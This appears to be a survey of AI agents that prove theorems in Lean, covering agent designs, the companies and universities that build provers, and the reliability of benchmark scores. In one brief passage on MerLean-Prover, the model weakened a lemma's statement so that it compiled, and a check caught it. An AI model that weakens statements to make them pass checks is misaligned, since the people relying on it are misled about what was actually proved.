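In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) give a complete record of their agent, AxProverBase, solving an algebra problem with Claude Opus 4.5. The problem is to prove that if x and y are elements of a ring and xy = −yx, then (x + y)² and (x − y)² both equal x² + y². A ring is a system with addition and multiplication in which xy and yx may differ, as they can for matrices.

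On paper, (x + y)² expands to x² + xy + yx + y², and the two middle terms cancel. The model saw this immediately. With the names changed and the second half left out, its first attempt was essentially this:

```lean
theorem sq_add_of_anticomm {R : Type*} [Ring R] (x y : R)
    (h : x * y = -(y * x)) : (x + y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have cross : x * y + y * x = 0 := by
    rw [h]
    ring
  ring_nf
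  rw [cross]
  ring
```

Lean rejected the proof of the lemma `cross`. After the rewrite, the goal was −(yx) + yx = 0, which is obviously true, but `ring` only works when xy = yx, so it made no progress. The main proof failed for the same reason. The related tactic `ring_nf` left the square unexpanded, so `rw [cross]` found no xy + yx to replace.

The agent then asked the model to write notes for its next attempt. The notes recorded that the `ring` tactics don't work here, that the square has to be expanded by hand, and that `cross` is correct and worth keeping. The second attempt, which also had the failed code and error messages to work from, replaced everything after `by`:

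```lean
  have cross : x * y + y * x = 0 := by
    rw [h, neg_add_cancel]
  rw [sq, sq, sq]                  -- write squares as products
  rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]   -- multiply out
  rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (x * y), cross, zero_add]
```

None of these rules requires that xy = yx. Lean accepted the proof, and a separate call to the model confirmed that the statement was unchanged. Library search did not visibly help. Its results were mostly about power series, polynomials and bit vectors and included none of the lemmas in the final proof, whose names the model supplied from memory.

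### What each part contributes

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase one part at a time and tested each version on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Without an agent, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about 5% of them in 20 attempts.

Repairing proofs in response to error messages improved results by far the most. With repair alone, AxProverBase solved about twice as many problems after 20 rounds as Hilbert solved in a single run on the same problems, and three times as many after 100 rounds. The full agent solved about four times as many as Hilbert, so repair alone was enough to reach roughly three-quarters of the final score.

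Memory came second. Without it, the model repeated the same mistakes every few rounds. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems than when it was given a record of its last five attempts, at 20% lower cost and with half as much variation between runs.

Search helped least, perhaps partly because it was tested after the model had access to error messages, which already flag invented theorem names. Putnam problems also depend less on the library than graduate algebra does, so search would probably matter more in research mathematics.

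The full agent also failed in different ways from the version with repair alone. The share of failed attempts whose first error was an unknown name fell from 13% to 7%, while the share with unsolved goals rose from 27% to 36%. The model was working less on Lean's vocabulary and more on the proof.

The agent's performance also depended heavily on the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro all solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts without an agent. But in the full agent with 50 rounds, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Much of the difference arose because the Gemini models kept trying to load files that didn't exist in the installed version of Mathlib. This was the first error in 56% of Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Pro's, compared with 1% or less for the Claude models.

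With a larger reasoning allowance, Opus solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench and 66% of FATE-H. The average cost across five benchmarks was $12.60 per problem.

### How four agents split a theorem

AxProverBase leaves the structure of the proof to the model. Other agents are more elaborate.

| Agent | Models in the main tests | How it splits a theorem | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | Into a tree of lemmas, up to five levels deep | Proof complete, or attempt limits reached |
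| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Into a graph of lemmas that different plans can share | Proof complete, or search budget spent |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro to discuss ideas | No fixed scheme | Budget of about $50 per Putnam problem, up to $1,000 for the hardest |
| MerLean-Prover | Claude Opus 4.7 | Into an ordered list of statements, revised after failures | Every statement proved, or time limit reached |

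Hilbert first gives the specialized prover four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, the general model writes a proof skeleton that splits the theorem into lemmas, and the prover gets four attempts at each lemma. For any lemma still unproved, the general model checks that it is true and then tries to write a short proof. If a failed proof runs past 30 lines, Hilbert stops trying to prove the lemma directly and splits it further. The first two levels of splitting bring most of the benefit. The score on MiniF2F was 75% with no splitting, 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three.

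An agent that uses a tree may prove the same lemma twice if two branches need it. LEAP keeps all its lemmas in one graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to every other plan. A theorem is proved once all the lemmas in any one of its plans are proved. When Kung's team turned off sharing between branches, LEAP's score fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on the Basic problems and from 56.7% to 40.0% on the Advanced ones.

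MerLean-Prover repairs its plan as it works. Li and colleagues describe a run on Burnside's theorem about permutation groups of prime degree, in which the plan grew from six statements to 32. One lemma compiled, but a check showed that the model had weakened its statement. Another lemma was false because it lacked a condition, so the agent corrected it before working further on a proof.

Since the plan can keep growing, a bad one can make a run take much longer. In eight runs on the Banach–Stone theorem, a result in functional analysis, MerLean-Prover took between 3.3 and 4.4 hours. In a separate pilot run, the plan grew to 58 statements and took 17 hours, possibly because it relied on mathematics that Mathlib covers poorly.

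Numina-Lean-Agent is the least structured of the four. It gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of Lean tools and lets it edit the file as it would any other program. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in 3,889 minutes, while LEAP took 822 minutes and MerLean-Prover took 789. These totals are weak evidence of how the scaffolds compare, because Numina-Lean-Agent spent more than half its time on a single problem and the three agents used different models.

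### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

The jump from zero to 12 Putnam problems with the same model suggests that it does. But that experiment compares an agent with no agent. To compare the effect of a better scaffold with that of a better model, we need to vary both. Kung and colleagues report enough results on the 30 Basic problems to do this roughly:

| Scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
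|---|---|---|
| None, 128 attempts | 6 | — |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 13 | 23 |
| LEAP | 25 | 27 |

With Gemini alone, LEAP's scaffold solves 12 more problems than Numina's. Adding Claude to Numina's scaffold raises its total by 10. Adding Claude to LEAP raises its total by only two, but LEAP had little room to improve because it had already solved all 24 problems outside geometry with Gemini alone, and geometry is very hard to do in Lean without special tools. The comparison may also be unfair to Numina, because Kung's team had to adapt Numina's scaffold to run on Gemini alone.

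In other experiments, the choice of general-purpose model had a larger effect. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The choice of specialized prover mattered much less. On MiniF2F, Hilbert scored 99.2% with the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and 98.4% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover.

A weaker model can even cost more to run than a stronger one. Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover with Claude Haiku, which is 15 times cheaper per token than Opus. On one theorem, Haiku needed a plan of nine statements and the run cost $26.24, while Opus needed three statements and its run cost $13.53. Haiku failed to finish two harder theorems within 12 hours.

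The claim is right about having an agent at all, but I don't think it holds for the choice between agents, where the model seems to matter at least as much as the scaffold. DeepSeek V4 Flash's high PutnamBench score in a simple loop also suggests this, since AxProverBase, with an older model, solved far fewer problems at a higher cost per problem.

A fair test of two scaffolds would use the same version of the same model, the same reasoning limit and the same version of Mathlib. It would also compare scores at equal total compute, since one attempt by AxProverBase can include 50 rounds of repair. Requena's team compares by tokens and finds that, with a limit of a million tokens per problem, AxProverBase solves about 40% of PutnamBench and Hilbert about 15%. However, AxProverBase used Claude Opus 4.5, while Hilbert used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

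Agents being compared should also have equal access to the web. AxProverBase can search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Finally, small differences in score should be checked with repeated runs. MerLean-Prover solved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of PhD qualifying exams, and the best earlier open-source agent solved eight. One of MerLean-Prover's ten proofs took longer than the four-hour limit, so its comparable score is nine.

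### What are specialized models still good for?

Training a model specifically for Lean works. On FATE-M, the easiest of the FATE algebra sets, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved four times as many theorems as DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model of the same size. Both models ran without an agent and used similar numbers of tokens. The agent AxProverBase did much better than either with the same average number of tokens, but it used a newer and stronger model.

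Small specialized models are also cheap to run, which matters for large projects. Xu and colleagues estimate that proving the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at AxProverBase's average price. The estimate is probably too high if most of the goals are easy, since AxProverBase used about 25 times fewer tokens per problem on FATE-M than on PutnamBench. Even so, the difference in cost would add up for a project that has to redo its proofs after every change.

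Speed matters most to someone who wants help in the middle of a proof. MerLean-Prover took an average of two hours and $118 for each theorem it solved in FormalQualBench, which is far too slow and expensive for that purpose. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a separate advantage because users can run them privately and keep the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only online.

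The main argument against specialized models is that they are narrow. Many Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and benchmarks often put the answer in the formal statement. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a system has to find the answer itself, general models get over 80% right and formal provers get under 10%. Specialized models also need retraining as Lean and Mathlib change. General models have outdated knowledge too, as Gemini's import errors show, but they are better at using error messages to correct it, and they improve without any work by the prover's developers.

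The cost advantage is also shrinking. Running DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a dollar per PutnamBench problem, and Xu's agent solved all of MiniF2F with GPT-6 Sol for an average of $0.17 per problem.

The two approaches can be combined. Liu and colleagues use a general model to find the answer and Goedel-Prover-V2 to write the proof. Hilbert uses its specialized prover for quick first attempts at lemmas, which saves money, and a successful attempt shows that the lemma is true. Leanstral 1.5 is a single model that is trained for Lean and runs as an agent. Proving routine lemmas inside a larger agent looks like the most promising use for small specialized models, because Lean catches their mistakes and the general model can take over when they fail.

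## Who builds neural provers, and what do they release?

Asher recalls that in late 2024 few organizations worked on AI for formal mathematics: a handful of research teams at large laboratories, the nonprofit Project Numina, and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean. Startups have since raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build provers, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish Lean proofs of major theorems. Most of these groups publish proofs, but many do not release their provers.

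### Frontier laboratories

The companies that build the largest general-purpose models use formal proofs mainly as evidence of what a model can do. The history of Lean in Lean FRO's *About* lists OpenAI's release of ChatGPT 5.5 in April 2026 together with a Lean-verified proof about Ramsey numbers, which the company had found using the model. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped establish a stronger bound on gaps between primes, again with Lean code.

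Anthropic produced its Fermat proof with a general-purpose research model that it has not released, but it put the proof on GitHub with a written walk-through. Anthropic also uses Lean internally, where Claude seems to test its hypotheses on partial formal proofs while looking for new results.

Google DeepMind still develops a dedicated prover, AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine Erdős problems in May 2026. The company also runs Formal Conjectures, a public catalogue of open problems stated in Lean that other developers' provers can attempt.

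Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* that models are currently trained on problems with easily checked answers, and that this training may not extend to research mathematics, where formal proofs could supply the reward instead. Meta released its agent framework, AutoformBot, and the Lean library that the framework produced from 26 textbooks. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the library, so anyone who wants to repeat the work has to pay for a strong model or host one.

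DeepSeek published the weights (trained parameters) of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Mistral AI published those of Leanstral. ByteDance described Seed-Prover 1.5 in a detailed paper.

### Companies founded for formal reasoning

Most of the theorem-proving startups expect to earn their money by checking software. Axiom presented itself as a way to make AI-generated code safe when it raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that Harmonic extended its prover, Aristotle, to C programs and Verilog hardware designs in October. Logical Intelligence built its prover, Aleph, for code from the start, and its *Aleph prover* presents Aleph's strength at competition mathematics as somewhat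 surprising.

Dahme, an investor in Math, Inc., acknowledges the risk in this plan in *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, which compares the company to Cadence, whose software checks chip designs before manufacture. Chip makers have to verify their designs because a mistake in silicon is irreversible, but no general rule requires anyone to verify AI-written software. Dahme calls the hope that verification will become normal "the central bet" and expects the first strong demand to come from governments. Math, Inc. already has support from DARPA, the US defence research agency, through a programme on AI for mathematics.

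Of the four startups, Harmonic has the most detailed public terms of access. When it raised its last funding round in November 2025, a news story carried by LexisNexis described Aristotle's API as free. The terms that Harmonic (2026) published in October require users to buy credits in advance for at least some features. Customers own the proofs they receive and may put them in open-source or academic projects, but may not use them to train a competing model. Harmonic can train its own models on what customers submit unless they opt out.

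Harmonic's terms also let the company change the model at any time and make everyone use the latest version, so a researcher may be unable to repeat a run later. Under the same terms, the customer is responsible for checking that a proof Aristotle calls "verified" proves the intended statement.

The other startups' tools are harder for outsiders to use. Math, Inc. (2026) invites people to register for early access to its agent, Gauss. It has also published a harness called OpenGauss, but SourcePulse's *OpenGauss by math-inc* notes that the harness needs Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex as a backend. Aleph was not publicly available in August 2026.

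### Nonprofits and universities

University groups depend on publications and on other people using their tools, so they have good reason to release everything. For example, Princeton made the weights of Goedel-Prover-V2 public, which allowed Pythagoras-Prover and Hilbert to build on it. Project Numina also released weights for Kimina-Prover and code for its agent.

Other academic projects focus on infrastructure. Columbia's contribution to the Fermat proof was Prove2Me, a platform that divides a theorem into small Lean statements and tracks the dependencies between them. According to DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind it, earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of the project and duplicated work. Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization* explains that outsiders can now connect their own agents or propose a paper for others to formalize. At EPFL in Switzerland,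 a team with philanthropic backing is developing open-source tools to formalize whole documents, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization*. Carnegie Mellon taught the first university course using Lean in 2015. It also hosts the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which Math, Inc. thanks for its support on sphere packing.

All of these groups depend on Lean FRO, which Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded in July 2023. Its supporters include the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Alex Gerko, who gave $10 million in July 2025, split equally between Lean FRO and a new Mathlib Initiative. Companies that rely on Lean have also begun to donate. Harmonic made its first donation in February 2026, and in July Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest single donation in Lean FRO's history.

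These groups overlap. De Moura is Lean FRO's chief architect and also works at Amazon Web Services. Tianyi Peng, who directed the Fermat project at Anthropic, leads the Columbia group that builds Prove2Me. This overlap helps good tools spread but also means a university's account of a company's result isn't always independent.

### What is open, and to whom?

The dates in the table show when each system came out or when the information about it was current. A dash marks missing information.

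| Group | Main prover or tool | What is public | How an outsider gets access | Disclosed funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) | Method of the original AlphaProof, catalogue of open problems | — | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, a general model (September 2026) | Lean code for some results | Paid access to released models | — |
| Anthropic | Internal Claude model (September 2026) | Fermat proof | None to this model; paid, discounted or free access to released ones | — |
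| ByteDance | Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) | Description of the method | — | — |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) | Weights | Download | — |
| Meta | AutoformBot (May 2026) | Code and Lean library | Download, plus a model from elsewhere | — |
| Harmonic | Aristotle (October 2026) | Proofs that users choose to publish; weights are closed | Prepaid credits | $295 million in three rounds, 2024–2025 |
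| Axiom | AxiomProver (November 2026) | Lean code for major results | — | $200 million, March 2026 |
| Math, Inc. | Gauss (March 2026) | OpenGauss harness, sphere-packing proofs | Register for early access | DARPA support, amount undisclosed |
| Logical Intelligence | Aleph (August 2026) | Corrections to PutnamBench | Not available | — |
| Princeton | Goedel-Prover-V2 (August 2025) | Weights and code | Download | — |
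| Project Numina | Kimina-Prover (2025), Numina-Lean-Agent (2026) | Weights and code | Download; the agent also needs Claude | — |
| DAPLab, Columbia | Prove2Me (2026) | Platform and its results | Connect an agent | — |
| Lean FRO | None; develops Lean | All of Lean's code | Free download | $5 million, July 2025, plus undisclosed gifts |

Harmonic has raised $295 million in total. *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports a $120 million round, and SiliconANGLE (2025) lists earlier rounds of $75 million and $100 million.

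### What the incentives reward

Startups work hard to prove famous theorems and rank first on benchmarks because investors and the press can recognize those achievements. By May 2026 Logical Intelligence's prover, Aleph, had solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, and in *Aleph Prover* the company advertised its top positions on several benchmarks. In August the company reported that Aleph had solved all 672 problems, after raising the spending limit step by step for the unsolved ones. The most expensive problem cost $1,468.74 and the whole set cost $49,713.80, a small amount for a company to spend on publicity for its prover.

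Size also attracts attention. In making the case for Math, Inc., Dahme lists formalizations of 3,500, 25,000 and 200,000 lines as a sign of accelerating progress. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 43.1 million lines for its proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that originally filled about 15,000 pages. These projects are hard, and their length is some indication of how long the agents can keep working. But a proof of the same theorem in half as many lines would be better for a library, even though it would look less impressive in an announcement.

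Companies have little incentive to contribute to shared libraries. Suppose a company needs class field theory, a large body of number theory, to prove a new theorem. It can formalize only the special cases it needs, or it can spend longer on a general version and get it into Mathlib, where competitors can use it for free. The general version is better for mathematics, but the company does all the extra work and its announcement is no more impressive.

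Background results can make up most of a formalization. Asher gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which took about 33,000 lines to formalize when two results from class field theory were assumed and 1.2 million when nothing was, so about 97% of the complete version was background. He points out that the Fermat, sphere-packing and unit distance projects each rebuilt their own background, in forms that are incompatible with each other and mostly never get added to Mathlib.

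Funding is similarly lopsided. The rounds listed above for Harmonic and Axiom total $495 million, about 50 times Gerko's gift to Lean and Mathlib. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because other gifts to Lean FRO have no published amount and the startups spend much of their money on computing power. Still, a small fraction of one funding round would greatly help the library's maintainers.

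Anthropic offers free and discounted access to outside researchers, including mathematicians working on formalization, and its grants for larger projects could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib. Logical Intelligence corrected 28 misstated PutnamBench problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted every correction. The Math AI Lab at the University of Washington organized student projects that used Aristotle to prepare contributions to Mathlib. Axiom is pursuing academic credit. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes its papers, which pair a conventional proof with a Lean proof from AxiomProver.

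Public proofs can also help competitors. Nine days after the release of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Axiom announced that it had built on that proof to prove an extended version for two families of number fields. 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026) reports that Axiom put its own Lean code on GitHub too. Publishing a proof is in a company's interest, since few people would believe a major result they couldn't check. Publishing the model gives up much more, because competitors can use it to produce the next result.

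Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library that is the closest thing to a common pool for machine-written mathematics. Everything in it is free to reuse. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the organizers hope that large contributors will eventually pay for the AI that reviews it. The organizers admit that they hardly have a budget even for the first reviews. They also acknowledge that the price of strong models may exclude some researchers, a problem for which they have no settled answer.

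### What outsiders cannot check

A formal proof can be convincing even when its origin is secret. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the Fermat proof, run Lean on it and confirm which axioms it uses without trusting Anthropic, but they can't learn from this how the proof was produced.

Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously, with only occasional high-level instructions, and wrote about six billion tokens. Nobody outside the company can rerun the model to test this. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the output would cost $150,000. The total cost is unclear because agents usually read far more than they write, and the announcement doesn't include the number of input tokens.

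Outsiders also don't know what the model was trained on. Kevin Buzzard's project had been working on the same theorem in public since 2024, and Claude's proof follows a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Training on this material would not make the proof any less correct, but the proof would then be weaker evidence that the model could formalize a theory that nobody had started formalizing.

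The largest gap in the record is information about failures. Laboratories choose which theorems to announce, so their lists of successes don't show how often their systems fail. Anthropic does disclose that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and that about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof came from those attempts. It doesn't say how many other large formalizations its model attempted.

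A partial replication is possible because Prove2Me is open and Anthropic describes the internal model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days. An outside group could repeat that experiment at modest cost.

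Open weights let outsiders test a prover and publish the results. Kung's team, for instance, published Goedel-Prover-V2's failure on the 2025 Putnam, which a company might not have advertised about its own product. Mathematicians can't give Logical Intelligence's Aleph a theorem of their own, though they can check any proof the company publishes. When Jiang (2025) asked Lean users about Aleph in *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, one replied that the company had revealed only that it used energy-based models, which score complete candidate answers instead of writing them word by word.

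## What do benchmark scores show?

A benchmark for neural provers is a list of formal statements, and a prover's score is the share it proves. Lean checks every proof, so these scores are more reliable than most scores in AI, where a person or another model has to judge the answers. But Lean doesn't check how many attempts a prover gets, whether the formal statements match the original problems, or whether the training data included the solutions.

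### Pass@k

A model may prove a theorem on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score means little without the number of attempts behind it. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the benchmark. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and use the estimate

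pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With n = 8 attempts and c = 2 successes, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them use only the six failures. Pass@4 is therefore about 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79.

The simpler method of putting p = 2/8 into the first formula gives 0.68, but its estimates are too low on average. For example, if p is 1/2, the true value of pass@2 is 0.75. If we estimate it from two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The simple method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of exactly 0.75.

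Making more than k attempts also reduces the noise. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) did this in *MiniF2F* and averaged the results. Leang and colleagues made exactly k attempts and counted a problem as solved if any succeeded, which is the same formula with n = k. This takes less compute, but the score depends more on luck.

### Scores at different budgets

A prover's pass@k can only go up as k increases, so comparing one model's pass@32 with another's pass@1,024 favours the second. Even equal values of k may not be comparable, because an "attempt" can be a single piece of text or hours of work by an agent. The PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026, which Requena and colleagues reproduce with each system's budget, has almost as many units as entries. These are some of them:

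| System | Solved, of 672 | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average, up to about $1,400 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | 1 attempt with about 100 tool calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| GPT-5 in a simple loop | 28 | 1 attempt with 10 tool calls |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 | 3,200 attempts |

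There is no fixed way to convert between budgets given in dollars, chip-days and attempts. A single attempt by Ax-Prover probably took more computation than many attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2. *Compile to Compress* (2026) lists closed systems next to its own provers, with a warning that their budgets were not measured the same way.

The budget can also change the ranking. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models in the same agent, with a budget of up to $200 per task. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the agent replaced it with a summary and continued. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks without a summary and 180 in total, while Claude Fable 5 solved 181, all without a summary. Fable therefore solved more than twice as many tasks as DeepSeek within one conversation, but almost the same number within the $200 budget.

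Arnal's team plots the number of solved tasks against dollars, tokens and turns, so that readers can compare models at any budget. This suits agents better than pass@k, because an agent already retries within a single run. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 in each of three runs, and 45 different tasks across all three. The second and third runs tripled the total cost but added only one or two solved tasks.

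### MiniF2F

MiniF2F contains 488 problems, split equally into a validation set for development and a test set for reporting scores. Its name refers to the "formal-to-formal" version of the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a prover receives a formal statement and returns a formal proof. Most of the problems are much easier than olympiad problems. Of the 244 in the test set, 20 come from the olympiad, 60 from American high-school contests, 130 from a collection of school-level exercises graded by difficulty, and 34 from other school and undergraduate material.

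People wrote the formal statements by hand, at about 15 minutes each. They mostly avoided geometry and combinatorics, which were hard to formalize at the time. For multiple-choice questions, they stated only the correct choice as a theorem. For questions of the form "find all x such that…", they put the answer in the statement and asked for a proof that it was correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this sometimes made a problem much easier.

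In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-f solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean with one attempt per problem. A program with no neural network, which searched through a list of Lean's standard tactics, solved 18.0%. By May 2026, an open model with 32 billion parameters had solved 93.3% within 32 attempts per problem, according to *OProver* (2026).

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems in miniF2F, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Others had been too easy, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers.

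Thirteen of the unprovable statements are in the test set, so the highest valid score on the original version is 231 out of 244, or 94.7%. Hilbert's 99.2% must therefore come from a version that corrects most of those statements.

Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. One keeps the supplied answers, and the other restores the competition wording, so the prover has to pick the right choice or find the answer itself. A small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 82.0% on the original test set, 74.2% on the first corrected version and 72.5% on the second. It proved 42 of the 45 most heavily simplified problems in their original form, but only 36 after the corrections restored their proper difficulty. However, it also proved eight of the 13 problems that had been impossible before they were corrected.

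Errors like these are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F but not PutnamBench. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them counted several times because the versions overlap. Most warnings point only to a possible fault, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. But for 398 of the warnings, the checks certified a real fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

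One faulty problem in the ProverBench benchmark concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The task is to prove that x + u√3 is a power of 2 + √3, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1 and y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u. The Lean version is even worse because it omits the condition u = y − 2x, so the claim covers every u.

Faulty problem statements can lower or raise a benchmark's scores. Ammanamanchi's team repaired 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions to two small provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the repaired statements and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, many statements were weaker than the original exercises, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score doesn't show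 that the individual problems are sound.

Repairs to MiniF2F have left at least five versions in wide use, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that researchers often don't specify which one they used. A difference of two or three percentage points between papers may only reflect the use of different versions.

### PutnamBench

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a harder benchmark, *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from the Putnam, the main undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. The first release had 640 problems in both Lean and Isabelle, 412 of them also in Rocq. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements over several months. Each statement took about 25 minutes to write per language, plus about 10 minutes for a second person to check. The Lean set later grew to 660 problems, and then to 672 with the 2025 competition.

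About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. A 2008 problem, for example, asks for all continuously differentiable functions f such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The answer is f(x) = x + n and f(x) = −x + n, where n is any integer. PutnamBench keeps this answer in a separate definition outside the theorem, so researchers can give the prover the answer and ask only for the proof, or hide the answer and ask for both.

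These statements had faults too. Soon after the benchmark came out in July 2024, users in the Lean Community chat noticed that several, including the 2008 problem, used Lean's notation for default values. Writing `(n : Nat := 5)` among a theorem's inputs only supplies 5 when someone uses the theorem without choosing n, so the theorem still has to hold for every n, not just for 5.

In 2024, GPT-4 solved one of the benchmark's 640 Lean problems, with ten attempts at each. The best method in any language solved four, in Isabelle. The problem GPT-4 solved was to prove that for all integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, then completed the proof with standard tactics.

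By late November 2025, the best published score was Hilbert's 462 out of 660 problems. Aleph Prover then completed the benchmark in four stages. According to Logical Intelligence (2025), the first run solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem. Later runs covered only the unsolved problems. The costs below include earlier failed runs on the same problem, except where the company had corrected the problem's statement.

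| Result published | Spending limit for the run | Newly solved | Average cost of these | Average time | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $100 | 500 | $23 | 2 h 48 min | 500 of 660 |
| December 2025 | $300 | 137 | $168 | 13 h 34 min | 637 of 672 |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 31 | $349 | 25 h 56 min | 668 of 672 |
| August 2026 | $1,000, then $500 more | 4 | about $1,084 | — | 672 of 672 |

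The figure for the last four problems is the difference between the total costs that Logical Intelligence published in January and August. Over all 672 problems, the company reports an average of $73.98 and just over six hours per problem. For the December run, it raised the limit and also made more use of expensive models, so the improvement over the first run reflects both a bigger budget and a different prover.

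Some of the benchmark's last problems were unsolved because they were misstated. Aleph had access to the English problems as well as the Lean statements, and by January it had proposed corrections 27 times when the two didn't match. Of the 35 problems left in December, Logical Intelligence had to correct 12 before Aleph could solve them.

Four other systems, Kung's LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent, MerLean-Prover and Axiom's AxiomProver, reportedly solved all 12 of the benchmark's problems from 2025. The price of a high but incomplete score has dropped sharply. Aleph's first 500 problems cost $23 each, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's 598 cost about a dollar each. Scores were still low in May 2026 when models had few attempts at each problem. In *OProver*'s comparison of open-weight models, none solved as much as 12% of PutnamBench within 32 attempts, and the model that scored 93.3% on MiniF2F solved 11.3%.

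### What does a full score prove?

A full score on PutnamBench, which no system came close to in 2024, shows at least that an agent with enough time and money can write valid Lean proofs for a wide range of hard undergraduate problems. It's less clear how much of the mathematics the agent had to discover for itself, because solutions to old Putnam problems are available in books and online.

Tsoukalas and colleagues argued in 2024 that direct contamination was very unlikely because nobody had yet written formal proofs of the PutnamBench problems for a model to memorize. That argument is weaker now that companies publish their Lean proofs and agents with web access can look things up while they work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a test on 32 of the problems with internet access switched off to prevent such lookups, but this doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

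Memorized informal solutions also matter more now. In 2024 and 2025, models could solve most Putnam problems in ordinary language but couldn't write the proofs in Lean, so remembering a solution helped them very little. Once an agent can formalize almost any argument it understands, remembering the argument may be enough to produce a formal proof.

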